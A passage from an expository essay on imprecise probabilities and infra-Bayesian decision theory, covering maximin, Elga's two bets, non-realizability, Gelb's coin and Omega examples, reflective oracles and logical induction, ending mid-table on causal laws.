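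The calculation assumes that the event has the same probability whichever way the coin lands. Suppose that someone who can influence the event also knows the result of the toss. The event might then have probability 0.3 after heads, when the agent holds f, and 0.7 after tails, when it holds g. The expected payoff is 0.3 in both cases, which is worse than h. Tossing a coin is therefore a good hedge when the event doesn't depend on the toss, as with the weather, but it doesn't help against an opponent who can predict the toss. For this reason, infra-Bayesians usually study deterministic policies and treat a random number generator as part of the environment, which may be able to bias or predict it.

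The agent must also stick to its original choice. Once the coin has landed heads, f's lower expectation is only 0.3, so an agent that recalculates will prefer h. This is another case of the preference reversal that the infra-Bayesian update prevents.

### The axioms behind maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler consider options whose payoff in each state of the world may be a lottery. Mixing two options then amounts to tossing a coin after the state is settled, so nothing that determines the state can respond to the toss. They impose six conditions on the agent's preferences:

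- The agent can compare any two options, and its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers a to b and b to c, some mix of a and c is better than b and another is worse.
- If a is at least as good as b in every state, it is at least as good overall.
- Mixing two options in the same proportion with a payoff that is the same in every state doesn't change which is better.
- If two options are equally good, any mix of them is at least as good as either.
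- The agent prefers at least one option to another.

By their theorem, an agent meets all six conditions exactly when it uses maximin with some credal set.

The exact theory has a stronger version of the fourth condition, in which mixing two options with any third option leaves the preference between them unchanged. A maximin agent's preferences over f and g violate it. The agent values both at 0.3, but mixing f equally with g gives the coin toss, worth 0.5, while mixing g with itself gives g, still worth 0.3. Mixing f with g hedges it, which mixing f with a payoff that is the same in every state can't do.

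The fifth condition, uncertainty aversion, is what makes the agent cautious. A Hurwicz agent with β = 3/4 violates it, since it values f and g at 0.6 each and the coin toss at only 0.5. Levi and Walley would reject the first condition, because their agents needn't be able to compare every pair of options. The theorem shows exactly what a maximin agent is committed to, but someone who doesn't share that agent's caution can reject the conditions without contradicting herself.

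### Least favourable priors

Maximin is closer to Bayesian theory than it looks. For a finite list of options that the agent can mix at random, the minimax theorem states that

max over mixes of min over P of E_P(mix) = min over P of max over options of E_P(option),

where P ranges over the credal set. The right-hand side describes a Bayesian who knows P and picks the best option for it. The distribution that leaves this Bayesian with the lowest expected payoff is the least favourable prior. In the example, she can expect max(p, 1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. The least favourable prior is therefore 0.5, and both sides of the equation are 0.5.

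The maximin mix is always optimal for a Bayesian with the least favourable prior, but she might not choose it, since at p = 0.5 she is indifferent between f, g and the coin toss. Without randomisation, the maximin choice may not be optimal under any prior in the set. This is true of option h, the maximin choice from the original three.

The least favourable prior also depends on the decision. Suppose f pays 2 instead of 1 if the event happens. The Bayesian's expected payoff is now max(2p, 1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/3. The maximin mix takes f with probability 1/3 and g with probability 2/3, and its expected payoff is 2/3 whatever p is. So with no new evidence, the agent acts as if the event had probability 1/2 in the first problem and 1/3 in the second, whereas an exact Bayesian would use the same prior for both.

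### Putting a prior over the credal set

A Bayesian might ask why the agent doesn't assign a probability to each distribution in its set. With a flat prior over the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the event has an average probability of 0.5, so f and g are worth 0.5 each and both beat h. For a single choice, averaging reduces any prior over the set to one distribution. The agent then has no reason to prefer Ellsberg's known urn, but it can compare all its options and learn by Bayes' rule.

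Choosing the prior is difficult because even a flat prior, which looks neutral, depends on how we describe the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ice in clouds, where the time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. Suppose all we know is that the time is between one and four hours. A flat prior over the time gives a probability of 1/3 that the time is less than two hours. If we measure the rate as the reciprocal of the time, the rate is between 1/4 and 1, and a flat prior over the rate gives a probability of 2/3 that the time is less than two hours. The set of all distributions over the range avoids this problem, because it is the same set under both descriptions.

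Peden and colleagues object that an agent with exact probabilities can't be neutral about everything at once. Someone who gives each of 1,000 tosses of a coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, they argue, must be almost certain that about 500 will land heads. This is true if she also treats the tosses as independent. But if she has a flat prior over the coin's bias, she considers every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, so the probability of getting between 450 and 550 is only about 10%. Either way, she has a definite opinion about the number of heads, and her ignorance gives her no reason to prefer one opinion to the other.

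Credal sets have a similar problem, since someone must choose whether the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7 or from 0.25 to 0.8. As in the betting game, an arbitrary prior does little harm if the agent will see plenty of evidence and one of its hypotheses is true. The arbitrariness matters more when the agent makes a decision only once, or when all its hypotheses are false.

### Is maximin too pessimistic?

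Under maximin, a single outlying distribution can determine the choice. Suppose 20 advisers put the probability of an event between 0.7 and 0.9, and one puts it at 0.35. An agent that includes all their opinions has a credal set from 0.35 to 0.9. If it can have either 0.4 for certain or a bet worth 1 if the event happens, it takes the 0.4, because the bet's expected value is only 0.35 in the worst case. Without the outlying opinion, it would value the bet at 0.7 and take it. The other 20 advisers have no influence on the choice, however good their record is.

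An agent using minimax regret takes the bet even with the dissenter included, since the largest regret is 0.05 for the bet and 0.5 for the certain payoff. The Hurwicz rule leads to the same choice for any β of 0.1 or more. Gärdenfors and Sahlin would ask whether the dissenter is reliable enough to count, which seems sensible but requires a reliability threshold.

Pessimism can also leave a maximin agent with nothing to gain from using data. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove this for a broad class of choices between treatments or policies where even unlimited data couldn't settle which is better.

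For a simpler example, suppose a doctor knows how well the standard treatment works, while a new one may be much better or slightly worse. If the trial data are noisy, any plan that adopts the new treatment after some results will sometimes adopt it when it is worse. In the worst case, that plan does worse than always using the standard treatment, so maximin keeps the standard treatment whatever the trial finds. Maximin wastes evidence in this way when a safe option is already the best possible in the worst case. In other cases it can use evidence, and the agent that planned to bet on whichever side of a coin came up more often profited from watching the tosses.

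Montiel Olea and colleagues also examine minimax regret. If the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many decision rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them sometimes choose the policy at random. A health authority might find it hard to defend a random choice to patients.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga's objection is that no rule for acting on imprecise probabilities is acceptable. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines an agent that gives a proposition H a probability of [0.1, 0.8]. Someone offers it two bets, one straight after the other:

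- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H in between and cares only about money. Taking both bets yields $5 for certain, so refusing both is a mistake. An exact agent can't make this mistake, because it wants A whenever its probability for H is below 0.6 and B whenever it is above 0.4. For the imprecise agent, the expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 on A and from −$7.50 to $10 on B. If it considers each bet separately, E-admissibility and maximality allow it to refuse both.

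Levi accepted this consequence. In his view, an agent need not act on the same distribution in both choices. Elga finds that implausible and considers several ways to avoid the consequence.

One option is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, which leads the agent to accept both bets. The agent must then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and Elga asks why it should have an exact price when its evidence is too vague to support an exact probability. The rule can also give inconsistent prices. If the agent knows nothing about which of three outcomes will occur, each has an interval of [0, 1] and a midpoint of 1/2, so the three probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

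Another option is to let choices change beliefs. An agent that refuses A would then narrow its interval for H to [0.6, 0.8], and so accept B. Elga objects that the agent has learned nothing about H by refusing A. By the same logic, someone who put on a raincoat should become more confident that it will rain.

A third reply is that the agent should choose a plan for the whole sequence. There are four plans: take neither bet, only A, only B or both. Taking both is best if the probability of H is between 0.4 and 0.6, only A is best below that range and only B above it. Taking neither is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it. Elga answers by comparing an agent that has refused A with one that never received the offer. Both agents now face B with the same money and the same beliefs, and B has the same consequences for each. He argues that rationality therefore can't require the first to accept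 B while allowing the second to refuse it.

This resembles the dispute about updating, which was over whether payoffs in branches that didn't happen should affect a choice. A planner will say its reasons for the plan still apply, while Elga will answer that an agent that cares only about money has no reason to care about its plan.

Maximin avoids this dispute if the agent looks ahead. If it has accepted A, its worst expected result is −$5 without B and $5 with it, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, it will refuse B too and end up with nothing. Foreseeing this, it accepts A and then B. Its choice about B depends only on what it already holds, so it doesn't need to stick to an earlier plan. Elga originally listed maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets, but in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) he concedes that it escapes his argument,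 and credits the point to Teddy Seidenfeld, and to Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Maximin still has the drawback seen with dilation, which is that an agent using it will sometimes pay to avoid information.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga failed to establish his claim. Bradley and Steele, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), consider Elga's assumptions too strong and argue that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets. They also object that Elga's reasoning would equally show that any two goods are comparable.

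The two bets are therefore a problem for an agent that applies a permissive rule one step at a time, but they don't show that rational beliefs must be exact.

### Why infra-Bayesians use maximin

Infra-Bayesians want guarantees about how an agent will behave in environments that its designers can't fully describe. Maximin by definition provides the best available guarantee. An agent that chooses h has an expected payoff of at least 0.4 if the event's probability is in the credal set, while an E-admissible agent may choose f, whose expected payoff could be as low as 0.3.

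Their second reason is learnability, which is a demanding requirement for a decision rule. An agent that starts out unsure which hypothesis is true must be able to eventually do almost as well as if it had known. Suppose the hypothesis is only that a slot machine's average payout is between 0.3 and 0.7 in every round. Maximin values the machine at 0.3, and if the agent keeps playing and averages well below that, it can reject the hypothesis. The Hurwicz rule with β = 1/2 values the machine at 0.5, but the machine could pay an average of 0.35 forever without contradicting the hypothesis. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* extends a general theory of regret bounds to hypotheses of this kind.

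Infra-Bayesians also claim that other rules reduce to maximin. For the Hurwicz rule, let Q be the distribution in the credal set under which the chosen option does best. Replace every distribution P in the set with the mixture

(1 − β)P + βQ.

The Hurwicz choice is then a maximin choice for the new set. With β = 1/2, for example, a Hurwicz agent might choose f, which does best when the event has probability 0.7. Averaging each probability from 0.3 to 0.7 with 0.7 gives a new range from 0.5 to 0.7. The lower expectations over this range are 0.5 for f, 0.3 for g and 0.4 for h, so maximin also chooses f. If the agent had instead broken the tie between f and g in favour of g, the new range would have been 0.3 to 0.5. The new set depends on what the agent wants as well as on its evidence, so the reduction reproduces the agent's choices but doesn't describe its beliefs independently of what it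 wants.

Infra-Bayesianism answers the charge of pessimism by giving the agent a prior over several hypotheses, each of which may be a credal set, and averaging their lower expectations. The agent therefore doesn't prepare for the worst of everything it can imagine. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to the hypothesis that the event's probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.01 to the dissenting adviser's 0.35. The bet is then worth 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.6965, and the agent takes it. A hypothesis that a meteor will destroy everything tomorrow gives every option a value of zero, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If that hypothesis were instead one more distribution in a single credal set, every option would have a lower expectation of zero.

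This answer requires exact probabilities for the hypotheses, which brings back the problem of choosing them. The agent is cautious only about what its hypotheses leave unspecified, so its behaviour depends heavily on which uncertainties its designers put inside a hypothesis and which they put in the prior.

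## The infra-Bayesian argument that Bayesian agents fail in unmodelled environments

Most of the arguments for credal sets so far concern scarce evidence. Infra-Bayesians add one that applies even when evidence is unlimited. They argue that a Bayesian agent can go on making bad forecasts and bad choices forever if none of its hypotheses is true, and that an agent acting in the real world is always in that position. Brittany Gelb presents the argument in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which opens the *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* sequence. It has four steps:

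1. The theorems which guarantee that a Bayesian agent will learn to predict its environment assume that its prior gives the true environment a positive probability.
2. An agent is part of the world it is learning about, and it can't contain an exact model of a world that contains it.
3. The true environment therefore has a prior probability of zero, and the theorems don't apply.
4. Without those theorems, nothing prevents the agent from making costly mistakes indefinitely.

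### What the merging theorem guarantees

Gelb relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P be an agent's distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and let Q be the true distribution. Suppose that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the total-variation distance between the two conditional distributions over the entire future shrinks to 0 as observations come in, so the agent's predictions converge to the true conditional probabilities.

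A prior that gives the true distribution some weight w > 0 meets this condition, because P(A) is then at least wQ(A) for every event A. Economists say such a prior has a "grain of truth".

The same inequality shows why the agent has to learn. Each forecast can be scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The agent's expected score is never above the true distribution's at any step, and its total shortfall can never exceed ln(1/w). With a prior weight of one in a thousand, that limit is about 6.9, however long the sequence. Since the expected shortfall at each step is nonnegative, the total can stay within the limit forever only if these shortfalls shrink towards zero.

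Even when the theorem applies, it covers only what the agent will observe under the policy it follows. For example, a gambler who never plays one of the slot machines may never correct a false belief about it.

A grain of truth is sufficient for learning but not necessary, so its absence doesn't show that an agent will fail. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two forecasters who watch a coin with a 0.65 probability of heads. One starts as if she had seen seven tails and the other as if he had seen seven heads, so their first forecasts for heads are 1/9 and 8/9. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 0.01 and both are close to 0.65. Neither forecaster had a grain of truth, because each spread the prior smoothly over all possible biases and so gave a bias of exactly 0.65 a probability of zero. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover this case, so QuantEcon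 explains the agreement with a different theorem.

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version for any two forecasters, in which either their forecasts converge in total variation or at least one of them is discredited. A forecaster is discredited if someone betting at the forecaster's odds can become infinitely rich while risking no more than a fixed stake. If an agent's forecasts never approach the truth, an outsider could therefore detect the error. But the agent may be unable to correct it, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent already has.

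### Why an agent can't model the world that contains it

Gelb calls the second step irreflexivity, meaning that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. In her example, a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of a man called Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, he would have a perfect model of himself.

That isn't obviously impossible, since a computer program can print its own source code. But when Bob runs his model to predict Omega, he must simulate Omega simulating Bob, who is simulating Omega, and the calculation never ends.

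A stricter version of the argument uses an environment that runs a copy of the agent's forecasting program before each coin toss. The environment produces tails if the agent's probability for heads is at least 1/2, and heads otherwise. The agent never gives the actual result a probability above 1/2, so after n tosses it has given the whole sequence a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. If its prior gave this environment a positive weight w, it would give the sequence a probability of at least w, which is impossible once 1/2ⁿ is smaller than w. So an agent that can compute its forecasts can't have this environment among its hypotheses, however many it has. The environment needs only slightly more computing power than the agent.

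Gelb also argues that no agent can treat every environment as possible, so its designers must choose a smaller class, and any class they can specify will consist of worlds far simpler than ours. She quotes Kosoy's remark that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

### Two coins that break Laplace's rule

Gelb illustrates the failure with an agent that forecasts coin flips as Stan did in the betting game. The agent assumes the coin has a fixed bias and starts with a uniform prior over it. By Laplace's rule of succession, its probability of heads on the next flip is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2).

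Suppose the coin lands heads on every odd toss and tails on every even toss. None of the agent's hypotheses allows for this, but its forecast converges to 1/2, which Gelb considers a reasonable approximation.

Now suppose the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | What comes next |
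|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 2/3 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 | 64 heads |

The forecast is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads and approaches 1/3 at the end of successive runs of tails, so it never converges. At the end of each run, the agent favours the side that is about to stop coming up. It corrects itself during the next run, but takes longer to do so each time.

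Whether these forecasts are usable depends on what the agent does with them. Suppose it can pay $0.50 for a ticket on either side that pays $1 if that side comes up. On the alternating coin, its forecast for heads is exactly 1/2 after an even number of flips and slightly above 1/2 after an odd number. It therefore buys heads only when the next flip is tails, and loses every bet. On the coin with doubling runs, its forecast is on the wrong side of 1/2 for only about the first third of each run, so it wins about two thirds of its bets. At this price, the agent does worse on the coin that Gelb considers harmless. At $0.52 a ticket, it would lose 11 bets on the alternating coin and then stop buying.

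The example also shows that some Bayesian guarantees hold without a grain of truth. Laplace's rule gives any sequence of n flips, including both of Gelb's, at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that any fixed bias gives it. The agent's logarithmic score is therefore never more than ln(n + 1) below that of the best fixed bias, which is about 6.9 after 1,000 flips. More generally, a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a prior weight w never scores more than ln(1/w) below that hypothesis, even if none of the Bayesian's hypotheses is true. The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong as a claim about prediction. But the guarantee compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, which may all be poor. It also covers only forecasting scores, and an agent that forecasts well by this measure can still make bad decisions.

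A Bayesian could also handle both coins with a slightly different set of hypotheses. Suppose the agent applies Laplace's rule to whether each toss repeats the previous one. The alternating coin never repeats, so after n flips the agent gives a change a probability of n/(n + 1). After 63 flips of the other coin, it has seen 57 repeats and 5 changes, so it gives a repeat a probability of 58/64, or about 0.91. After 1,023 flips, that probability is 0.99, and the agent is badly wrong only when a run ends. But its designers would have to think of this regularity in advance, and some other sequence would defeat the new hypotheses too.

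### What a credal set says about the second coin

An infra-Bayesian can describe the coin with doubling runs by the credal set [1/3, 2/3], because the share of heads so far never converges and keeps moving between values near these limits. If the agent pays $0.30 before every toss for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, its average profit per ticket will never be much below three cents in the long run. An agent that trusted a forecast of 2/3 and paid $0.60 for every ticket would have lost an average of about 27 cents a ticket by the end of each run of tails.

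But the set leaves out the order of the tosses, which is all a forecaster needs to know about this coin. The hypothesis is also false if the interval means that each toss has a probability of heads between 1/3 and 2/3 given the past tosses, because the pattern determines each result. Under that hypothesis, a run of 64 heads would have a probability of at most (2/3)⁶⁴, or about 5 in a trillion. The true sequence would still lie outside the agent's hypotheses. To allow for it toss by toss, the interval would have to be [0, 1], which gives no basis for any bet.

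The interval is therefore useful as a claim about long-run averages, which is enough for an agent that buys the same ticket before every toss. It doesn't protect an agent whose opponent chooses when to trade, because the opponent could offer tickets on heads only during the runs of tails.

### The Omega game

Gelb's main example, which she calls Dutch-booking Bayesians, involves an opponent, Omega, that chooses which bets to offer. There are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and each have a probability of 1/2 of being "yes". Omega asks one of the questions. The other player can answer "yes" or "no", gaining $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or can refuse to bet. Omega can predict both the true answers and what the player would say.

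Bob is a Bayesian who thinks that his choice of answer has no effect on the truth. He expects to be right half the time, so a bet looks worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, and he accepts. But he would get both questions right with a probability of only 1/4. In all other cases Omega can pick a question that he will get wrong, so his expected payoff is

1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475.

Bob would make the same mistake with any joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice, as long as the distribution doesn't depend on what he would say. Once Omega asks a question, at least one of "yes" and "no" has a probability of at least 1/2 under that distribution. Betting on that answer has an expected payoff of at least $0.05, so Bob bets.

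Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains all of these distributions. It fixes the probabilities of the answers and leaves Omega's choice completely open. Her plans have these lower expectations:

| Ingrid's plan | Worst case | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on either question | Omega asks one she gets wrong whenever it can | −$0.475 |
| Bet on A, refuse B | Omega asks A only when she would get it wrong | −$0.50 |
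| Refuse both | None | $0 |

She refuses both, though this would not be the best choice under any single distribution in her set. The same was true of the certain payoff of 0.4 in the earlier example.

Bob wins $1.10 in a quarter of the rounds on average, so the game isn't a Dutch book by the standard definition, although Gelb describes it as one with a guaranteed loss. Bob loses only in expectation, but repetition makes a loss close to certain. After 100 rounds he is down $47.50 on average, with less than one chance in 100,000 of being ahead. The game doesn't contradict de Finetti's theorem, because Bob's prices are coherent. He loses because he has a false belief about how Omega chooses.

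Bob could drop that belief by treating his own answer as evidence about the truth. He can then assign a probability of 1/4 to "yes" being correct, given that Omega asked the question and he answers "yes", and likewise for "no". These probabilities are consistent with each other and lead him to refuse. He could also learn them from experience if his hypotheses include an environment in which any answer he gives has a 3/4 probability of being wrong. Gelb anticipates this, and holds that Bob must either lose money or accept an odd causal structure in which his answers affect the truth.

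The odd belief would protect Bob in this game but could mislead him elsewhere. If one of the questions were whether a dam will fail tonight, Bob might answer "yes" to make the dam safer. He could avoid this mistake by treating his answer as evidence about the outcome rather than an influence on it, but he would then need a decision rule that uses the evidence when he bets and ignores it when he thinks about the dam.

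Without such a hypothesis, more rounds won't help him. If he always answers "yes", he will notice that the correct answer to the questions he gets is usually "no", and switch. But Omega predicts the switch, and Bob keeps losing.

If Bob instead answers by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, he is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and his expected payoff is +$0.05. Ingrid would also choose the coin if she could, because its lower expectation is $0.05, while that of refusing is zero. Refusing is therefore her best maximin choice only if she can't randomise privately or thinks that Omega may foresee the result. If Omega picks its questions at random, refusing costs her $0.05 a round.

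The game does show that an agent can suffer persistent losses against a good predictor if its probability distribution leaves out its own policy. Bayesians can respond in several ways, most of which enlarge the set of hypotheses.

### A prior over every computable world

The largest familiar class contains every environment that a computer program can generate. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives a program of L bits a weight of roughly 2^−L, so simple environments get more weight than complicated ones. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under such a prior.

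This prior handles both of Gelb's coins because a short program can generate either sequence. If the program is 100 bits long, the agent's total shortfall in logarithmic score is at most about 69, and its forecasts soon become almost perfect. Gelb's coins are therefore evidence against small hypothesis classes, a conclusion that a Bayesian can accept.

However, the prior is not computable, so irreflexivity returns at a higher level. No program in AIXI's hypothesis class can compute AIXI's behaviour, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI. If two such agents met, each would face a non-realizable problem.

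Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine what happens if the agent tries to predict its own actions with the same kind of mixture it uses for observations. They consider an environment that repeats each action, either 0 or 1, back to the agent as its next observation. They show that for some sequences of actions, the mixture never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will match the action. The guarantee fails because the actions may come from a process outside the agent's hypotheses.

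The failure depends partly on the technicality that the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter expect that this won't extend to environments with randomness, but leave the question open. Their proof also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions that cause the failure, so they don't know whether the agent would ever choose them itself.

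### Agents that can predict each other

Another response is to look for hypotheses that include agents like the predictor itself. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this as the grain-of-truth problem in 1993. They wanted a rich class of strategies for repeated games that includes the best strategy for a player who is uncertain about the others' strategies.

Small classes like this are easy to find. One example, for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some date or until someone defects, and then defect forever. If a player is sure that the opponent uses a strategy in this class, then at least one of the player's best replies is also in the class. But this class fits only one game, which the players must already know.

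Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a general solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the earlier paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original version of the problem, and provided a proof. Both papers use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

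A program can query the oracle about whether some program outputs "heads" with a probability above p. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. Consider a program that queries whether it will itself output "heads" with a probability above 1/2, then outputs "tails" if the answer is "yes" and "heads" if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program outputs "heads" with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Randomness thus removes the contradiction that an environment could create by doing the opposite of what a deterministic agent forecasts.

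The class of strategies that programs can compute with this oracle contains every computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for Bayesians who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. Wyeth and colleagues prove that when such Bayesians play a known repeated game, they eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, one player wins if two pennies match and the other wins if they differ. If the players care mostly about the current round, each ends up choosing heads about half the time.

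In the Omega game, if Omega learned about Bob only through a reflective oracle, it could find out how likely he was to say "yes", but not how his private randomisation would turn out. If Bob answered at random, he would earn his $0.05 a round.

Wyeth and colleagues explain why earlier impossibility proofs don't apply to their solution. John Nachbar's proof requires that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that picks only actions the randomising one had some minimum chance of picking. The oracle class sometimes lacks such a deterministic strategy. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that players almost never learn to predict one another if their payoffs are changed by small random amounts, because a rational player randomises only when two actions are exactly equal in value. The oracle solution excludes arbitrary changes of this kind,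 and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the values are exactly equal. This is mathematically valid, but it relies on an exact equality that real agents couldn't arrange.

If the players don't know which game they are in, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under its prior may explore too little. Wyeth and colleagues therefore switch to Thompson sampling, in which the agent occasionally draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. The probability that each player is close to a best response then tends to 1.

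*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that models itself as part of the world. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own actions. The paper uses reflective oracles to give such agents a grain of truth over a class that includes all computable universes.

Because the agent is uncertain about its own actions, it treats its choice as evidence about agents that resemble it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple universes makes this reasoning natural, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Such an agent could refuse Omega's bets without a credal set, because it could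 treat its own answer as evidence that the answer is wrong.

These results refute the claim that an agent can never give positive probability to a world that contains it, but they don't help designers build such an agent. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Wyeth and Hutter consider the main weakness of such agents to be that they need unlimited computation. All the players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify in the real world, except perhaps for an agent predicting itself or for members of a common culture.

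### Changing how beliefs are updated

Two other responses keep exact probabilities but change the way the agent learns.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced logical induction in 2016. A logical inductor is a program that assigns prices to statements, such as "the millionth toss will be heads", and revises them over time. It sets the prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits by betting against them while risking only a limited amount. This standard is close to Vovk's requirement that a forecaster shouldn't be discredited, but it applies only to opponents with limited computing power.

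A logical inductor doesn't need the true environment among its hypotheses. If a coin follows a simple pattern, a trader that noticed the pattern would grow rich unless the inductor's prices came to reflect it, so eventually they do. If the environment inverts the inductor's forecasts, the price for heads settles near 1/2, much as the reflective oracle's answers do. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor is computable, so the impossibility of modelling oneself exactly is less of an obstacle than the infra-Bayesian argument suggests. But the known algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long the agent will be wrong. The guarantees also cover only beliefs, so an agent still needs a way to choose actions, and a single forecasting error can lead to a fatal decision even if the others are harmless.

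Tempered posteriors are more practical. The agent raises the likelihood of the data to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior, which makes it learn more slowly. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that ordinary Bayesian regression can predict badly when its assumptions about noise are wrong, and that a suitable η can fix this.

Take again the agent that gave odds of 243 to 1 on a red-heavy urn after a lead of five red balls, although the urn was evenly mixed. With η = 1/5, the odds would be only 3 to 1. But a lead of 25 restores the odds of 243 to 1, and leads of that size are common after 600 draws. For the coin with doubling runs, tempering changes Laplace's rule to

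(η × heads + 1) / (η × flips + 2),

which still swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 in the long run. Nor does it help Bob, who will accept Omega's bet under any single distribution that ignores his own answer. Tempering makes an agent less overconfident among its existing hypotheses, but it doesn't add the one that is missing.

### Does learning require simulating the truth?

A reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether irreflexivity is a problem for learning. Suppose a hidden function assigns a number to every graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them). The learner has two hypotheses. Either the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or it is the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. No known method computes either number efficiently for large graphs, so an efficient learner can't simulate either hypothesis.

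But the learner can find out which hypothesis is true with one query, by submitting a graph with n points in which every pair is joined. If the answer is n, the first hypothesis is true, and if the answer is 1, the second is. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

The reply under the essay accepts the example but calls it contrived. It argues that, outside such cases, a class that an agent can feasibly learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. To avoid non-realizability in practice, designers would need a class that they can specify without already knowing almost everything, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. The reply describes finding such a class as extremely implausible.

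The reader is right that an agent can identify a hypothesis without being able to simulate it. In the example, though, the learner still can't predict the number for a large, irregular graph after identifying the function, and an agent often needs such predictions to act. The reply also doesn't prove non-realizability, because it is a judgement about which classes people are likely to find. That judgement is plausible for the physical world and counts against requiring an exact description of the universe, but an approximate description may be good enough for many tasks, as the guarantee for logarithmic scores suggests.

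The Omega game shows where an approximation can fail. Bob's forecast of 1/2 for each answer is a mild error by the logarithmic score, about 0.13 a round worse than the correct probability of 1/4. Yet it turns an expected gain of $0.05 into an expected loss of $0.475. A credal set can avoid this kind of loss by not assigning a single probability to Omega's choice, but only if its designers know which part of the world to treat this way.

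## Credal sets as an agent's hypotheses

A learning agent needs hypotheses about whole histories of actions and observations, and its choices partly determine which history occurs. Infra-Bayesians therefore use causal laws as hypotheses. A causal law assigns each policy a credal set over the histories that could follow from it.

### From environments to causal laws

A policy and an environment together give every history a definite probability. Gelb's second essay, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), illustrates this with a bird facing three levers, which release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the bird begins with lever 1, stays with it after getting seeds and switches to lever 2 after getting none. The first two steps can go in four ways:

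| First step | Second step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lever 1, seeds | Lever 1, seeds | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Lever 1, seeds | Lever 1, no seeds | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Lever 1, no seeds | Lever 2, seeds | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Lever 1, no seeds | Lever 2, no seeds | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

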